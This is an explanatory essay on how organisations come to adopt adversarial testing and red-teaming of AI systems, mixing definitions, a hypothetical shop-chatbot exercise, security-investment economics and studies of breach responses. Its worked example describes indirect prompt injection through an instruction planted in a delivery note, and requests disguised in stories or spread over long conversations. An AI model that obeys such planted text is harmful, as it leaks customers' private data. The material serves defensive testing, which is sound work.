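# How organisations come to adopt adversarial testing and red-teaming of AI systems

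## What adversarial testing of AI is and what counts as adopting it

Adversarial testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means deliberately trying to make the system fail, leak information or do something it should not, to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which people or tools act as an attacker or a hostile user, and the group that does it is called a red team. Some companies that train AI models do this work, and so do some of the far more numerous organisations that build those models into products or use them in their own operations. Whether they start early or only after something has gone wrong depends a good deal on what counts as starting.

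Official definitions are close to this one but not identical. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often done with the developers and often under controlled conditions. The 2023 US executive order on AI begins its definition with the same words, then lists harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reproduces that definition in full. Google's guide for software developers, *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, also includes input that causes harm by accident, so a tester may ask an innocent-looking question about health or religion as well as try to trick the system. Microsoft's red team also poses as ordinary users.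 In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) think that a harmful answer to such a user is probably worse than the same answer to someone who worked to extract it.

AI red-teaming has no settled definition. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. According to CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), participants generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, though some practitioners dispute even that. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a specification on AI red-teaming in April 2025, and *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, an entry in the register of the German standards institute DIN, lists it as in development. Two organisations that say they red-team may therefore be doing rather different things.

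Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red-teaming to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began to act as attackers against classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. Microsoft's AI red team, official since 2018, at first looked mainly for conventional security holes and for inputs that evade classifiers. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few AI specialists without a military or security background knew the term. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest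 AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice has lost part of its original scope, because red-teaming once meant questioning a plan from its conception, whereas many AI companies attack a product they have already built.

### A shop's chatbot, from first attack to release

A hypothetical shop wants a chatbot on its website. It rents the language model from an AI company and connects it to the order records, so that customers can ask where a parcel is. Before launch, the head of online sales finds a budget and asks two security engineers to attack the chatbot for two weeks. The fifteen steps in Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) also begin with the decision to launch a red team, the budget and any contract with a third party. The attack itself comes only at the eighth step.

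The testers start with the possible harms and work back to the attacks that could cause them, as Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend. At the shop, a stranger might read someone's address and purchases, the chatbot might promise a refund that nobody authorised, or an intruder might use the chatbot to get into other systems. To see whether they can cause these harms, the testers claim to be another customer, and they wrap a forbidden request in a story or spread it over a long conversation. They leave an instruction in a delivery note to see whether the chatbot follows it. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, works because language models have difficulty distinguishing their operator's instructions from other text they process. The testers also act as ordinary customers, including confused and upset ones, and check the conventional software around the model, which is easy to overlook.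 In an AI video service that Microsoft's team examined, a malicious file could reach internal resources through an outdated video-processing component.

Testers log each attempt with the exact input, the answer, the version of the chatbot and the damage that could follow. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so they repeat any attack that works and count how often it succeeds. The planted delivery note, say, exposed another customer's address in 7 of 50 tries.

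Other people then repair the leak. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. Google Research describes a similar division, but Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 practitioners in China and found several organisations where the same people attacked and repaired the system. The shop's developers could add a line to the chatbot's instructions about keeping addresses secret. A sounder repair is to change the database connection so that the chatbot can fetch only the logged-in customer's orders, because Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model which reads untrusted text may output any private information it holds. After the repair, the testers attack again. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from OWASP, a volunteer body for software security, includes remediation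 in its eight phases of red-teaming, and Majumdar and colleagues consider testing a mere performance unless fixes are tracked and verified.

When the second round ends, one serious finding is still open. The shop's head of online sales decides whether the chatbot goes live, with the engineers' report as advice. Google's guide also gives tests an advisory role, in which measurements of unrepaired risks can inform a launch decision. If the shop had given its engineers a veto, they could have blocked the launch on the basis of the same two weeks of work.

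A clean report would have given the head of online sales less assurance than they might hope for, because red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, according to CSET. CSET also notes that the results describe the system at one moment, and the AI company may update the rented model the following month.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

Organisations sometimes also use the term "red-teaming" for other ways of testing AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs and a fixed scoring method, which makes it easy to compare models. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure harms somebody has already defined, whereas red-teaming takes more human effort and can find new ones. A benchmark of a thousand stock questions would give the shop's chatbot a score, but none of the questions would involve a delivery note. The distinction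 is not sharp in practice, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes automated forms of red-teaming that are close to safety benchmarking.

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a computer system. Much AI red-teaming descends from it. A penetration tester might well find the shop's outdated server, but could regard an abusive or false answer from the chatbot as outside the job, because nobody has broken in. An audit compares a system or an organisation with a stated standard. An auditor might ask for the shop's test report and check that somebody resolved the findings, without attacking anything. Ren and colleagues observe that red-teaming, algorithm auditing and content moderation increasingly overlap. This complicates any count of adopters, because a company may do red-teaming under another name or call other work red-teaming.

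### Who does the testing

An in-house team knows the system and can begin while the product is still secret. Firms also sell adversarial testing as a service, and OWASP publishes criteria for choosing among providers and tools. Outside experts in fields such as medicine or chemical weapons bring knowledge that security engineers lack. OpenAI has used external testers for its frontier releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

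A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a weakness, and it can continue after a system launches. Members of the public can also take part in organised exercises without any skill in attacking systems. According to *Reality Check* (2025), they help find failures across cultures and languages, and they think of uses that experts would not. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) finds broad support for large programmes of this kind but few attempts to run them.

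Governments also test AI systems. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence has run secure tests of frontier models (the most capable ones) and their safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing how well advanced US models can hack. External testing covers all these outside testers, from hired firms to government institutes.

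Automated tools can help with any of these. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT generates variants of an attack and scores the answers, so it tests more than people could by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues still leave it to people to choose what to attack and to judge answers in specialised fields.

### Developers and deployers

A developer trains an AI model, and a deployer builds it into a product or uses it in its own work. The shop is a deployer, and the company that rents out the model is a developer.

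The developer can find out what information the model holds, what it will output to any user, and how easily prompts can get past its safeguards. It can also retrain the model, as Microsoft did when it put its Phi-3 language models through repeated rounds of attack and repair before release. But it has not seen the systems the model will be connected to, such as the shop's order database. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of one language model used both to assist with creative writing and to summarise patient records, where the second use clearly carries much more risk. CSET points out that tests of the model alone will not reveal failures that arise when it exchanges data with other services. Only somebody with access to the finished system can look for those failures. The deployer has that access but usually cannot retrain the model, so it fixes problems by changing permissions,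 filters and connections.

A deployer may also have to find its AI systems before it can test them. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* advises organisations to begin by listing every AI system in operation and naming an owner for the risks of each.

In December 2025 the European standards body ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which divides duties along similar lines and allows one organisation to hold several roles. AI News gives the example of a financial firm that adapts an openly available model to detect fraud and so counts as both developer and operator. HackerOne, which sells testing services, reports in *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* that the standard requires security testing before release, expects operators to test again before deployment, and encourages independent testing. A developer's test therefore does not release the deployer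 from testing, and evidence that developers test is only weak evidence that deployers do.

### Four levels of adoption

Suppose the shop never repeats its two-week exercise. It has adopted adversarial testing in a thin sense only. Four levels are worth keeping apart:

- An organisation has tested once.
- It tests regularly, on a schedule or at every major change.
- It tests with outsiders.
- Its tests have the power to delay or stop a release.

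Each level leaves different evidence. A single report shows that a test took place, while regular testing should leave a series of reports. A contract or a named tester is evidence of outside testing. A written rule is evidence of power over releases, and a launch that somebody held back is better evidence. Organisations do not always reach the levels in this order. A small deployer without security staff may hire a firm for the only test it ever does, and a large developer may let an in-house team block releases but use no outside testers. Power over releases probably matters most where testing comes late, and Ren and colleagues found that testing often comes after the product is finished and just before public release. At any level, an organisation can have a policy or a team in name while its practice barely changes, which scholars call symbolic adoption.

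### Three clocks for one organisation

The lag is the time between a starting point and the adoption of testing. The starting point can be when somebody shows that the weakness exists, when it harms someone else, or when it harms the organisation itself. Adoption is proactive if it comes before the weakness harms the organisation and reactive if it comes after.

A second hypothetical shop puts its chatbot online in January 2023. In March 2023 researchers publish an attack that works on chatbots like it. In February 2024 a rival's chatbot leaks customers' orders. In November 2024 the shop's own chatbot gives somebody's address to a stranger. The shop hires a firm for a single test in December 2024, begins quarterly tests in June 2025, and in March 2026 gives its security chief the right to stop a release.

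| Clock starts | First test, by a hired firm (December 2024) | Quarterly tests (June 2025) | Power to stop a release (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers show the weakness (March 2023) | 21 months | 27 months | 36 months |
| A rival's customers suffer harm (February 2024) | 10 months | 16 months | 25 months |
| The shop's own customers suffer harm (November 2024) | 1 month | 7 months | 16 months |

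The shop's spokesman can truthfully say that it acted within a month, even though a security researcher can also truthfully say that it took three years to do anything binding. A proactive adopter can also be slow. If the shop had ordered its first test in October 2024, before its own leak, it would count as proactive despite having waited 19 months after the researchers' warning.

The starting point used to measure the lag before adoption also affects which organisations appear in the data. A study that measures the lag from an organisation's own harm leaves out those that tested early enough to avoid harm. Organisations that have never tested have no completed lag, so an average over adopters makes adoption across the whole population look faster than it is. For a deployer that buys its first chatbot years after researchers published the attack, the fair starting point is presumably the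 purchase.

### Why start dates are hard to observe

Outsiders can rarely tell when an organisation began testing. Microsoft is among the more open companies, but even its own account gives several possible dates. Its AI red team grew out of earlier red-teaming at the company, became official in 2018, and counts its published operations from 2021. Security Boulevard's *Google Launches Red Team to Secure AI Systems Against Attacks* (2023) treats July 2023, when Google announced its team, as the launch. But SecurityWeek describes a team that plays the adversary against real products, and Google released a report on types of attack with the announcement, so the team had presumably been at work for a while.

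Many organisations do not announce their adversarial testing. CSET lists understandable reasons, including proprietary data and the risk of showing attackers how a company looks for its own weaknesses, and Ren and colleagues add fear of reputational damage. Often there is no team to announce. Three of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed were engineers who did red-teaming on the side, and a deployer's two-week exercise may leave only an internal report.

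Observers who date adoption by a company's announcement will date it too late if the company founded a team quietly and mentioned it only after an incident. They will then overstate the lag and mistake a proactive adopter for a reactive one. They will date adoption too early if the company announced a team that did little for its first two years.

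## Theories of why organisations test early, late or not at all

An organisation may leave its AI untested because nobody has thought of testing it, or because somebody has compared the cost with the likely benefit and decided against it. Economists have studied that comparison in some detail. Sociologists give more weight to the influence of regulators, rivals and professions than to the organisation's own calculations. The theories predict different starting times for testing, so evidence on when organisations begin can help to choose between them.

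### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. The potential loss, L, is the money a breach would cost multiplied by the probability of an attack. If the firm spends nothing more on protection, an attack will succeed with probability v, so the expected loss is vL.

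If the firm spends z, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z,v). Gordon and Loeb assume that each further dollar reduces this probability by less than the one before, and that no finite sum reduces it to zero. The benefit of spending z is [v − S(z,v)]L, and the firm chooses z to maximise this benefit minus z. It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. If the first dollar would reduce the expected loss by a dollar or less, the firm should spend nothing.

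The best amount to spend depends on how fast S falls, and Gordon and Loeb work it out for two families of functions. In the first, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is. In the second, S = v^(αz + 1). For both, the best amount is less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In the first family, the largest possible share is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25% when β is 1, about 30% when β is 2, and approaches 1/e as β grows.

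Under the formula S = v^(αz + 1), the firm spends nothing when vulnerability v is very low, and also when v is very high, because highly vulnerable information is too expensive to protect. With α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, spending pays only if v lies between roughly 10% and 70%. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company that wants to sell one of its units, when so many people already know of the plan that monitoring them all would cost too much. A manager who thinks that anybody can get a chatbot to ignore its instructions, whatever the engineers do, might reason the same way and never order a test.

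### A shop with $10 million at stake

Suppose that the shop with the chatbot would lose $10 million if a stranger extracted its customers' orders, and that somebody is certain to try, so L is $10 million. Let S = v/(1 + az), with a = 0.00001 per dollar, so that the first $100,000 spent halves the probability of a leak. The best amount to spend is (√(avL) − 1)/a if avL is greater than 1, and zero otherwise.

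| Believed probability of a leak (v) | Expected loss without spending | Best spending | Share of expected loss | Probability that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $0 | 0% | 1% |
| 2% | $200,000 | $41,000 | 21% | 1.4% |
| 4% | $400,000 | $100,000 | 25% | 2% |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $216,000 | 22% | 3.2% |
| 50% | $5,000,000 | $607,000 | 12% | 7.1% |

At 1%, the first dollar spent on protection would save exactly one dollar and each later dollar would save less, so the shop spends nothing. At 10%, it spends about $216,000, which reduces its total cost (the spending plus the remaining expected loss) from $1 million to about $532,000.

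The spending has to cover repairs as well as tests. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats testing and repair of AI systems as one repeated process, whose value depends on whether testers still reach unresolved vulnerabilities and whether earlier repairs hold.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) derives a similar threshold for firms that deploy AI. It multiplies a measure of the system's capability by a measure of the loss from a breach, and if the product is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing on AI-specific defences. Above 1, the firm should add defence for each unit of AI it deploys, equal to the square root of the product, minus one. A product of 4, for example, requires one unit of defence per unit of AI. A shop that replaces its chatbot with a much more capable one could cross the threshold immediately, even if it has had no incident.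 If this theory is right, some proactive testing should begin when firms upgrade their AI.

### How far the 37% bound reaches

Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% was a general limit. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proves that the limit holds whenever S is "log-convex" in spending, which means roughly that each further dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the previous dollar, or a smaller one.

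Without that condition the limit can fail. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs a case that meets all the original assumptions but where the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. If one technical requirement about the smoothness of the curve is dropped, the figure can come close to 100%. The examples start from threats that a fixed sum can eliminate. If spending $900,000 would eliminate an expected loss of $1 million, and each dollar reduces the loss by about the same amount, the firm should spend the full $900,000. The shop's repair to its database connection may be a fix of this kind.

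Hausken (2006), in *Returns to information security investment*, tried curves of other shapes. According to the review by Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, some of these curves make the best level of spending jump rather than grow smoothly as vulnerability rises. Gordon and Loeb's original model also leaves out attackers who change their plans when a firm improves its defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a calculating attacker and finds that a defender's best choice may be to spend as much as the full potential loss, and that the best choice can switch abruptly between spending everything and spending nothing. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper by Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, accepts that the 37% rule does not always hold.

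*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore states too firmly that organisations should spend no more than a third of the expected harm on controlling AI agents. This advice holds only for some shapes of S, and Willemson sees no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's families matches any real threat. Gordon and Loeb also excluded potentially catastrophic losses, so their model suits a shop that might leak addresses better than an AI developer worried that its system could help somebody build a weapon.

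The zero in the table matters more than the 37% for explaining when organisations start testing. Fixed costs make zero the best amount to spend in more cases. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can buy protection in small amounts, but a testing company may well charge a minimum fee. At v = 2% the shop gains only about $17,000 from spending $41,000, so an additional fee of $20,000 would turn the gain into a loss.

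By contrast, a firm has more reason to invest in protection that lasts. Krutilla and colleagues extend the model over many years, adding the rate at which protection wears out and the rate of return that the firm requires on its money. If the two rates add up to 50% a year, the shop that believes its risk is 1% should maintain protection worth about $41,000 instead of none. It is uncertain how long a test of an AI system stays useful, because providers change the models they rent out.

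### Costs that fall on other people

A firm that makes this calculation has reason to count only the losses it will bear itself. Suppose the shop's customers would bear $9 million of the $10 million loss, through fraud and lost time, and could not recover it from the shop. L is then $1 million for the shop. At v = 10%, the shop's best choice is to spend nothing, although spending $216,000 would be best for the shop and its customers together.

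The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls this "rational underinvestment". The underinvestment can be large. Krutilla and colleagues describe an extension of the Gordon–Loeb model in which the socially optimal spending can exceed the firm's entire expected loss once the harm to others is at least 172% of that loss. The figure follows from the 37% (1/e) bound. At 172%, the total expected loss is e times the firm's own, so 1/e of the total equals the firm's entire loss.

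Customers rarely see how careful a firm is, which makes it hard for them to reward care. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* points out that customers have to trust firms to secure their data. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a model published by the Bank of Canada, firms under-invest when clients cannot observe their spending, even though firms may try to signal it. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of security or shifting the burden of attacks from clients to firms.

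Lelarge shows that firms on a shared network also invest too little in protection, because each firm's investment makes the others safer and the firm cannot charge them for this benefit. In some cases, a firm's incentive to protect itself falls as more of the others protect themselves. Deployers that rent the same language model may be in a similar position. If one finds a weakness and the developer fixes it, they all benefit, so each has some reason to wait for another to pay for the test.

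If organisations delay testing because others bear the harm, those whose customers bear most of it should test late, and should start when a law, a court or a contract shifts the loss onto them. The theory would be weakened if these organisations tested as early as similar ones that bear the whole loss themselves.

### Learning from an incident

The probability v is only what the firm believes, and Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple procedure for finding it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly argues that an organisation cannot estimate the harm its agents might do if it cannot reconstruct what they did, and so cannot know what controls are worth.

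An insurer in the same example also has a chatbot, with $10 million at stake and the same curve S. The shop and the insurer both put the probability of a leak in any one period at 1%. The shop's estimate is little more than a guess, whereas the insurer has records of many comparable systems.

Statisticians can describe such beliefs with a Beta distribution, whose two numbers work like counts of periods with and without an incident. The shop's belief is Beta(0.1, 9.9) and the insurer's is Beta(1, 99). The average probability is the first number divided by the sum of both. It is 1% in each case, so neither firm spends anything.

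Then each firm suffers one leak in one period and adds 1 to its count of incidents. The shop now estimates the probability of a leak at 1.1/11, or 10%, and spends $216,000 on testing. The insurer's estimate rises only to 2/101, or about 2%, and it spends about $41,000. The insurer would need ten such periods in a row to reach 10%. If a testing company also charges a minimum fee of $20,000, the insurer still spends nothing, because its gain before the fee is only about $16,600.

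An organisation can therefore reasonably delay testing when it has little evidence, and a single incident may not be enough to change its decision. An outsider who sees the insurer do nothing after a leak cannot conclude that its managers are careless.

But the calculation so far ignores the evidence that testing produces. Suppose the shop thinks that one chatbot in ten is weak, with a 10% probability of a leak, and that the other nine are safe. The average probability of a leak is still 1%, so the shop should not pay for repairs blindly. If a perfect test showed which kind of chatbot it had, the shop would pay for repairs only when they were needed, and the test would be worth about $47,000. A test that finds the weakness half the time would still be worth about $23,000. For an insurer that is certain of a 1% risk in every one of its systems, the test is worth nothing, because no result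 would change what the insurer does. The organisations that know least about their systems therefore have the most to gain from a first test, and scarce evidence justifies postponing expensive repairs better than it justifies refusing a cheap test.

If organisations learn in this way, those with little experience should react most strongly to an incident, and the reaction should fade slowly. After one quiet period, the shop would still put the probability at about 9% and spend about $203,000. It would be evidence against the theory if experienced organisations reacted as strongly as beginners, or if testing budgets collapsed within a year when nothing new had happened. A collapse could also have another explanation. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) deals with attacks that come in clusters, and a firm that expects a cluster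 has good reason to spend quickly after one attack and less once the cluster has passed.

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) found that US organisations hit by ransomware widened their range of security products more than similar organisations did. They may have learned from the attack, but demands from customers or regulators afterwards could also explain the change.

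### Rules, peers and professions

DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field become similar. They described three causes: pressure from governments and other organisations they depend on, imitation when nobody is sure what works, and norms that professionals learn in training and carry between employers. An organisation can adopt a practice for any of these reasons even if it has suffered no harm and the practice does not make it more efficient.

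The shop would be under pressure if a card company refused to process its payments until it had seen a test report. If such pressure explains when organisations start testing, start dates should cluster around legal deadlines and contract renewals. There is some evidence for this explanation from ordinary computer security, where the need to comply with rules frequently drives investment, according to earlier research cited by Hajizada and colleagues. The explanation would be weaker if organisations covered by a rule started no earlier than similar organisations outside it.

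Imitation should be common in AI testing, because the practice has no settled definition and few managers can judge its results. Hajizada and colleagues also cite a study of Finnish security managers who followed others when choosing security products. If managers imitate, organisations should start testing soon after prominent rivals announce that they test, and should choose the same kind of test. But a burst of adoption after a rival's announcement is weak evidence of imitation, since the rival and its followers may all have read about the same attack. It would be better to compare organisations that heard about the attack at the same time but had different rivals. If those whose rivals tested started no sooner than the others, imitation would look like a poor explanation.

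One theory is that the professional norms of an organisation's staff influence when it starts testing. A security engineer who has commissioned penetration tests for ten years will probably think it odd to launch a chatbot without one. If the theory is right, companies with established security departments will start early, and others will start after they hire from such departments. Microsoft, which has had an official AI red team since 2018, fits this prediction, but one company is weak evidence. If most organisations hired security specialists only after they began testing, the norms would be a result of adopting testing and could not explain it.

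### Testing in name only

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often create departments, policies and job titles because society expects them. These bring legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not they help with the work. When they would interfere with the work, an organisation can adopt them symbolically through decoupling, which means keeping them separate from the work and avoiding a close look at the gap.

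Suppose business customers ask the shop's software supplier whether it red-teams its chatbots. The supplier can satisfy them by appointing a red team. Giving the team the power to stop a release would cost the supplier much more, and customers would struggle to see the difference. Meyer and Rowan's theory thus predicts that policies and titles will appear soon after outsiders begin to ask for them, and that regular tests, independent testers and power over releases will come much later, if at all.

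A gap between policy and practice does not by itself establish symbolic adoption, because a sincere company also needs time to hire people and learn the work. The company's actions over the following years are better evidence. If it makes more repairs and starts to hold back unsafe releases, the early gap was probably just a slow start. The theory also does not easily explain companies that test for years before telling anybody, since an organisation gains no legitimacy from work that outsiders do not know about. Google's AI red team may be an example, as it had presumably been at work for a while when the company announced it.

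### The S-shaped curve

Rogers (1962), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, collected studies of how new practices spread, from hybrid maize among farmers to new drugs among doctors. The share of adopters typically rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, forming an S-shaped curve over time. In Rogers's account, people adopt a practice largely because they hear about it from others who have tried it. Adoption is therefore slow at first, when few people have tried the practice, and slows again when few are left to persuade.

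A common mathematical version makes growth proportional to the share that has adopted multiplied by the share that has not. If the share of organisations that test their AI takes three years to rise from 1% to 10%, it needs slightly less than three more years to reach 50%, and about as long again to reach 90%. Somebody looking at the 10% would probably underestimate how soon testing would become normal. But the early figures would also fit a practice that stops at 15%, and nobody can tell the two cases apart until growth starts to slow.

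Rogers also argued that innovations spread faster when people can see the benefits, try the practice on a small scale and fit it to what they already do. Adversarial testing is easy to try once, but its benefits are hard to see. In later work, Rogers wrote that preventive innovations spread slowly because their benefit is that something bad does not happen. A shop that tests its chatbot and has no leak cannot show other shops that the testing prevented one.

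An adoption curve that is steepest at the very start, or that jumps when a law takes effect, would count against spread by contact. An S-shaped curve does little to confirm it, because a gradual fall in the price of testing can produce the same shape if each organisation starts when the price drops below its own Gordon–Loeb threshold and most thresholds lie near the average. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to see which organisations adopt next. They should be the ones in touch with earlier adopters if Rogers is right, and the ones with most to lose if organisations decide by weighing costs and benefits.

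### Near misses and other people's accidents

An organisation can also learn from harm that nearly happened. Suppose the shop's chatbot gives an honest customer a stranger's address, and the customer reports it and deletes it. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, observed that such an event is evidence of both danger and safety, since the accident could have happened but did not. If the shop counts the report as an incident, its estimate of the probability of a leak rises from 1% to 10% and it spends $216,000. If it counts the month as another one without an incident, the estimate falls to 0.9% and it spends nothing.

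*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments in which people who knew about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often than people who did not. Near misses might therefore reassure organisations and postpone testing. If they act as warnings instead, organisations that recorded near misses should start testing earlier than similar organisations that had none. Starting at the same time or later would count against the warning theory.

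Learning from other organisations' accidents costs less than learning from one's own, and *Vicarious Learning from the Failures and Near-Failures of Others* (Kim and Miner, 2007) found evidence that US commercial banks did so. How much the shop learns from a rival's leak depends on how similar it thinks the rival is, and it learns nothing if its managers decide that their chatbot is quite different. If it gives the leak a tenth of the weight it would give one of its own, its estimate of the probability of a leak rises to about 2% and it spends about $41,000, as much as the insurer spent after a leak in its own chatbot.

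Organisations that learn from others' accidents will start testing soon after a well-publicised one, and those with similar systems will start soonest. They will count as proactive, even though someone else's accident prompted them. If only the organisation that had the accident changes its behaviour, or if organisations with very different systems respond just as much, learning from others' accidents is probably not the reason. Near misses are harder to study than accidents because organisations rarely have to disclose them.

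## What firms change after a security breach

Breaches are easier to study than near misses, because US firms that lose personal data usually have to disclose it. Researchers can therefore compare what breached firms did afterwards with what similar, unbreached firms did over the same period. They have mostly looked at security products, job advertisements and spending. Most of the firms are ordinary businesses and hospitals, which resemble companies that deploy AI more than those that develop it.

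### Security products before and after ransomware

Hajizada and colleagues began with 102 US organisations that had publicly disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020. They paired each with an organisation that had disclosed no attack, was in the same narrow line of business and had about as many employees. A commercial database recorded which security products all 204 organisations had in 2018 and in 2022.

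NIST divides security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Hajizada and colleagues counted how many of the five each organisation covered with at least one product. In 2018, organisations that later suffered an attack covered an average of 1.54 functions, and the others covered 1.51. By 2022, the averages were 2.42 and 1.93.

The attacked organisations' average rose by 0.88, while the other group's rose by 0.42 without any attack. The attacked organisations would presumably have seen about the same 0.42 rise without the attacks, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the attacks' effect. Difference-in-differences corrects for this by subtracting 0.42 from 0.88, which leaves 0.46. From unrounded data, Hajizada and colleagues estimate 0.471, and their standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.81.

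| Average per organisation | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Others, 2018 | Others, 2022 | Estimated extra rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security functions (of 5) | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 | 0.471 |
| Core product types (of 4) | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.637 |
| All product types (of 12) | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 | 0.863 |
| Total security products | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 | 1.510 (not significant) |

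The four core types are firewalls, software that controls who can log in, protection for individual computers and servers, and systems that collect security alerts in one place. The attacked organisations added about two core types for every three organisations, while the others added none. For total products, the confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 3.3, so the attacks may have had no effect on the number of products or a large one. (The averages in the table imply an extra rise of 1.43 products, and rounding does not explain the gap between that and 1.510.)

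About 47% of the attacked organisations' rise in functions matched growth that unattacked organisations also showed. That share was about 65% for the twelve product types and zero for the four core types. Somebody who interviewed only the victims and attributed every new function to the attack would estimate its effect at almost twice its actual size. Some of the shared growth may not be real. Hajizada and colleagues think the 2022 database covered more products than the 2018 one, which would raise both groups' figures even if nobody had bought anything.

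The data don't show how soon an organisation responded to its attack, so one that bought a firewall within a week looks the same as one that waited two years. An organisation attacked in January 2019 had almost four years to react before the end of 2022, while one attacked in December 2020 may have had little more than one. Hajizada and colleagues left their 2020 figures out of the comparison because they could not tell whether an entry came from before or after the attack. Even a firewall bought in 2019, before an attack in 2020, counts as part of the response.

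The unattacked organisations may have been reacting to attacks too. If a hospital bought a backup system after reading about an attack on another hospital, its purchase raised the comparison group's average and so lowered the estimate. The 0.471 would then measure only the additional effect of being the victim, and would understate the overall effect of ransomware on security. Undisclosed attacks in the comparison group would also bias the estimate downward. The method also assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the attacks. They started level in 2018, but one year of data from before the attacks is not enough to check whether their earlier growth rates matched.

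Hajizada and colleagues also report that attacked organisations turned more to the largest vendors and to "platform" vendors, which sell at least two types of security product.

This finding deserves less weight than the one on functions, because it depends heavily on how zeros were handled. The analysis used logarithms after adding 0.01 to each count, and on that scale a move from no products to one counts for more than twice as much as a move from one to seven. In plain averages, the attacked group started lower but had caught up by 2022, when the two groups had almost the same number of products from platform vendors (7.31 and 7.25).

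### New staff and how soon firms look for them

Job advertisements carry dates, so they give a better idea of how quickly firms respond. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, matched US breach announcements with online job advertisements from 2010 to 2020. They compared 1,435 firms that had a breach with more than 87,000 that had none, over the six months before and after each firm's first breach. Before the announcement, the two groups' hiring did not differ significantly.

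After a firm's breach was announced, the probability that it advertised at least one security job in a given month rose by 2.1 percentage points more than in the comparison group. The increase was 1.3 points in the first three months and 3.4 points in the next three, so the response was clearest after about three months. The true delay is longer, because Bana and colleagues count from the announcement, and some states give firms 30 to 60 days to report a breach after noticing it. Hiring someone after advertising the job takes further time.

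The breach itself is probably the cause. When hackers or card fraudsters took digital data, the probability rose by 3.6 percentage points, but the loss of paper documents or portable devices had no effect. Breached firms did not advertise more jobs outside security, law and public relations, so general growth does not explain the result.

But the response is small. Breached firms posted about 0.4 more security jobs a month, compared with an average of 3.2. The study's 2025 journal version estimates the additional wages for security, legal and public-relations staff at about $62,000 a year, roughly the pay of one employee. The study also counts database and network administrators as security staff, though they may do little security work.

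Firms also look for people to handle the publicity. *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that they recruit public-relations staff more quickly than security staff, and the 2025 version reports the same. The 2022 version does not show this difference, but it counts public-relations staff together with lawyers. The increase for the combined group was 1.5 points in the first three months and 4 points in the next three. Firms may recruit lawyers more slowly, which would mask a faster increase in public-relations recruitment.

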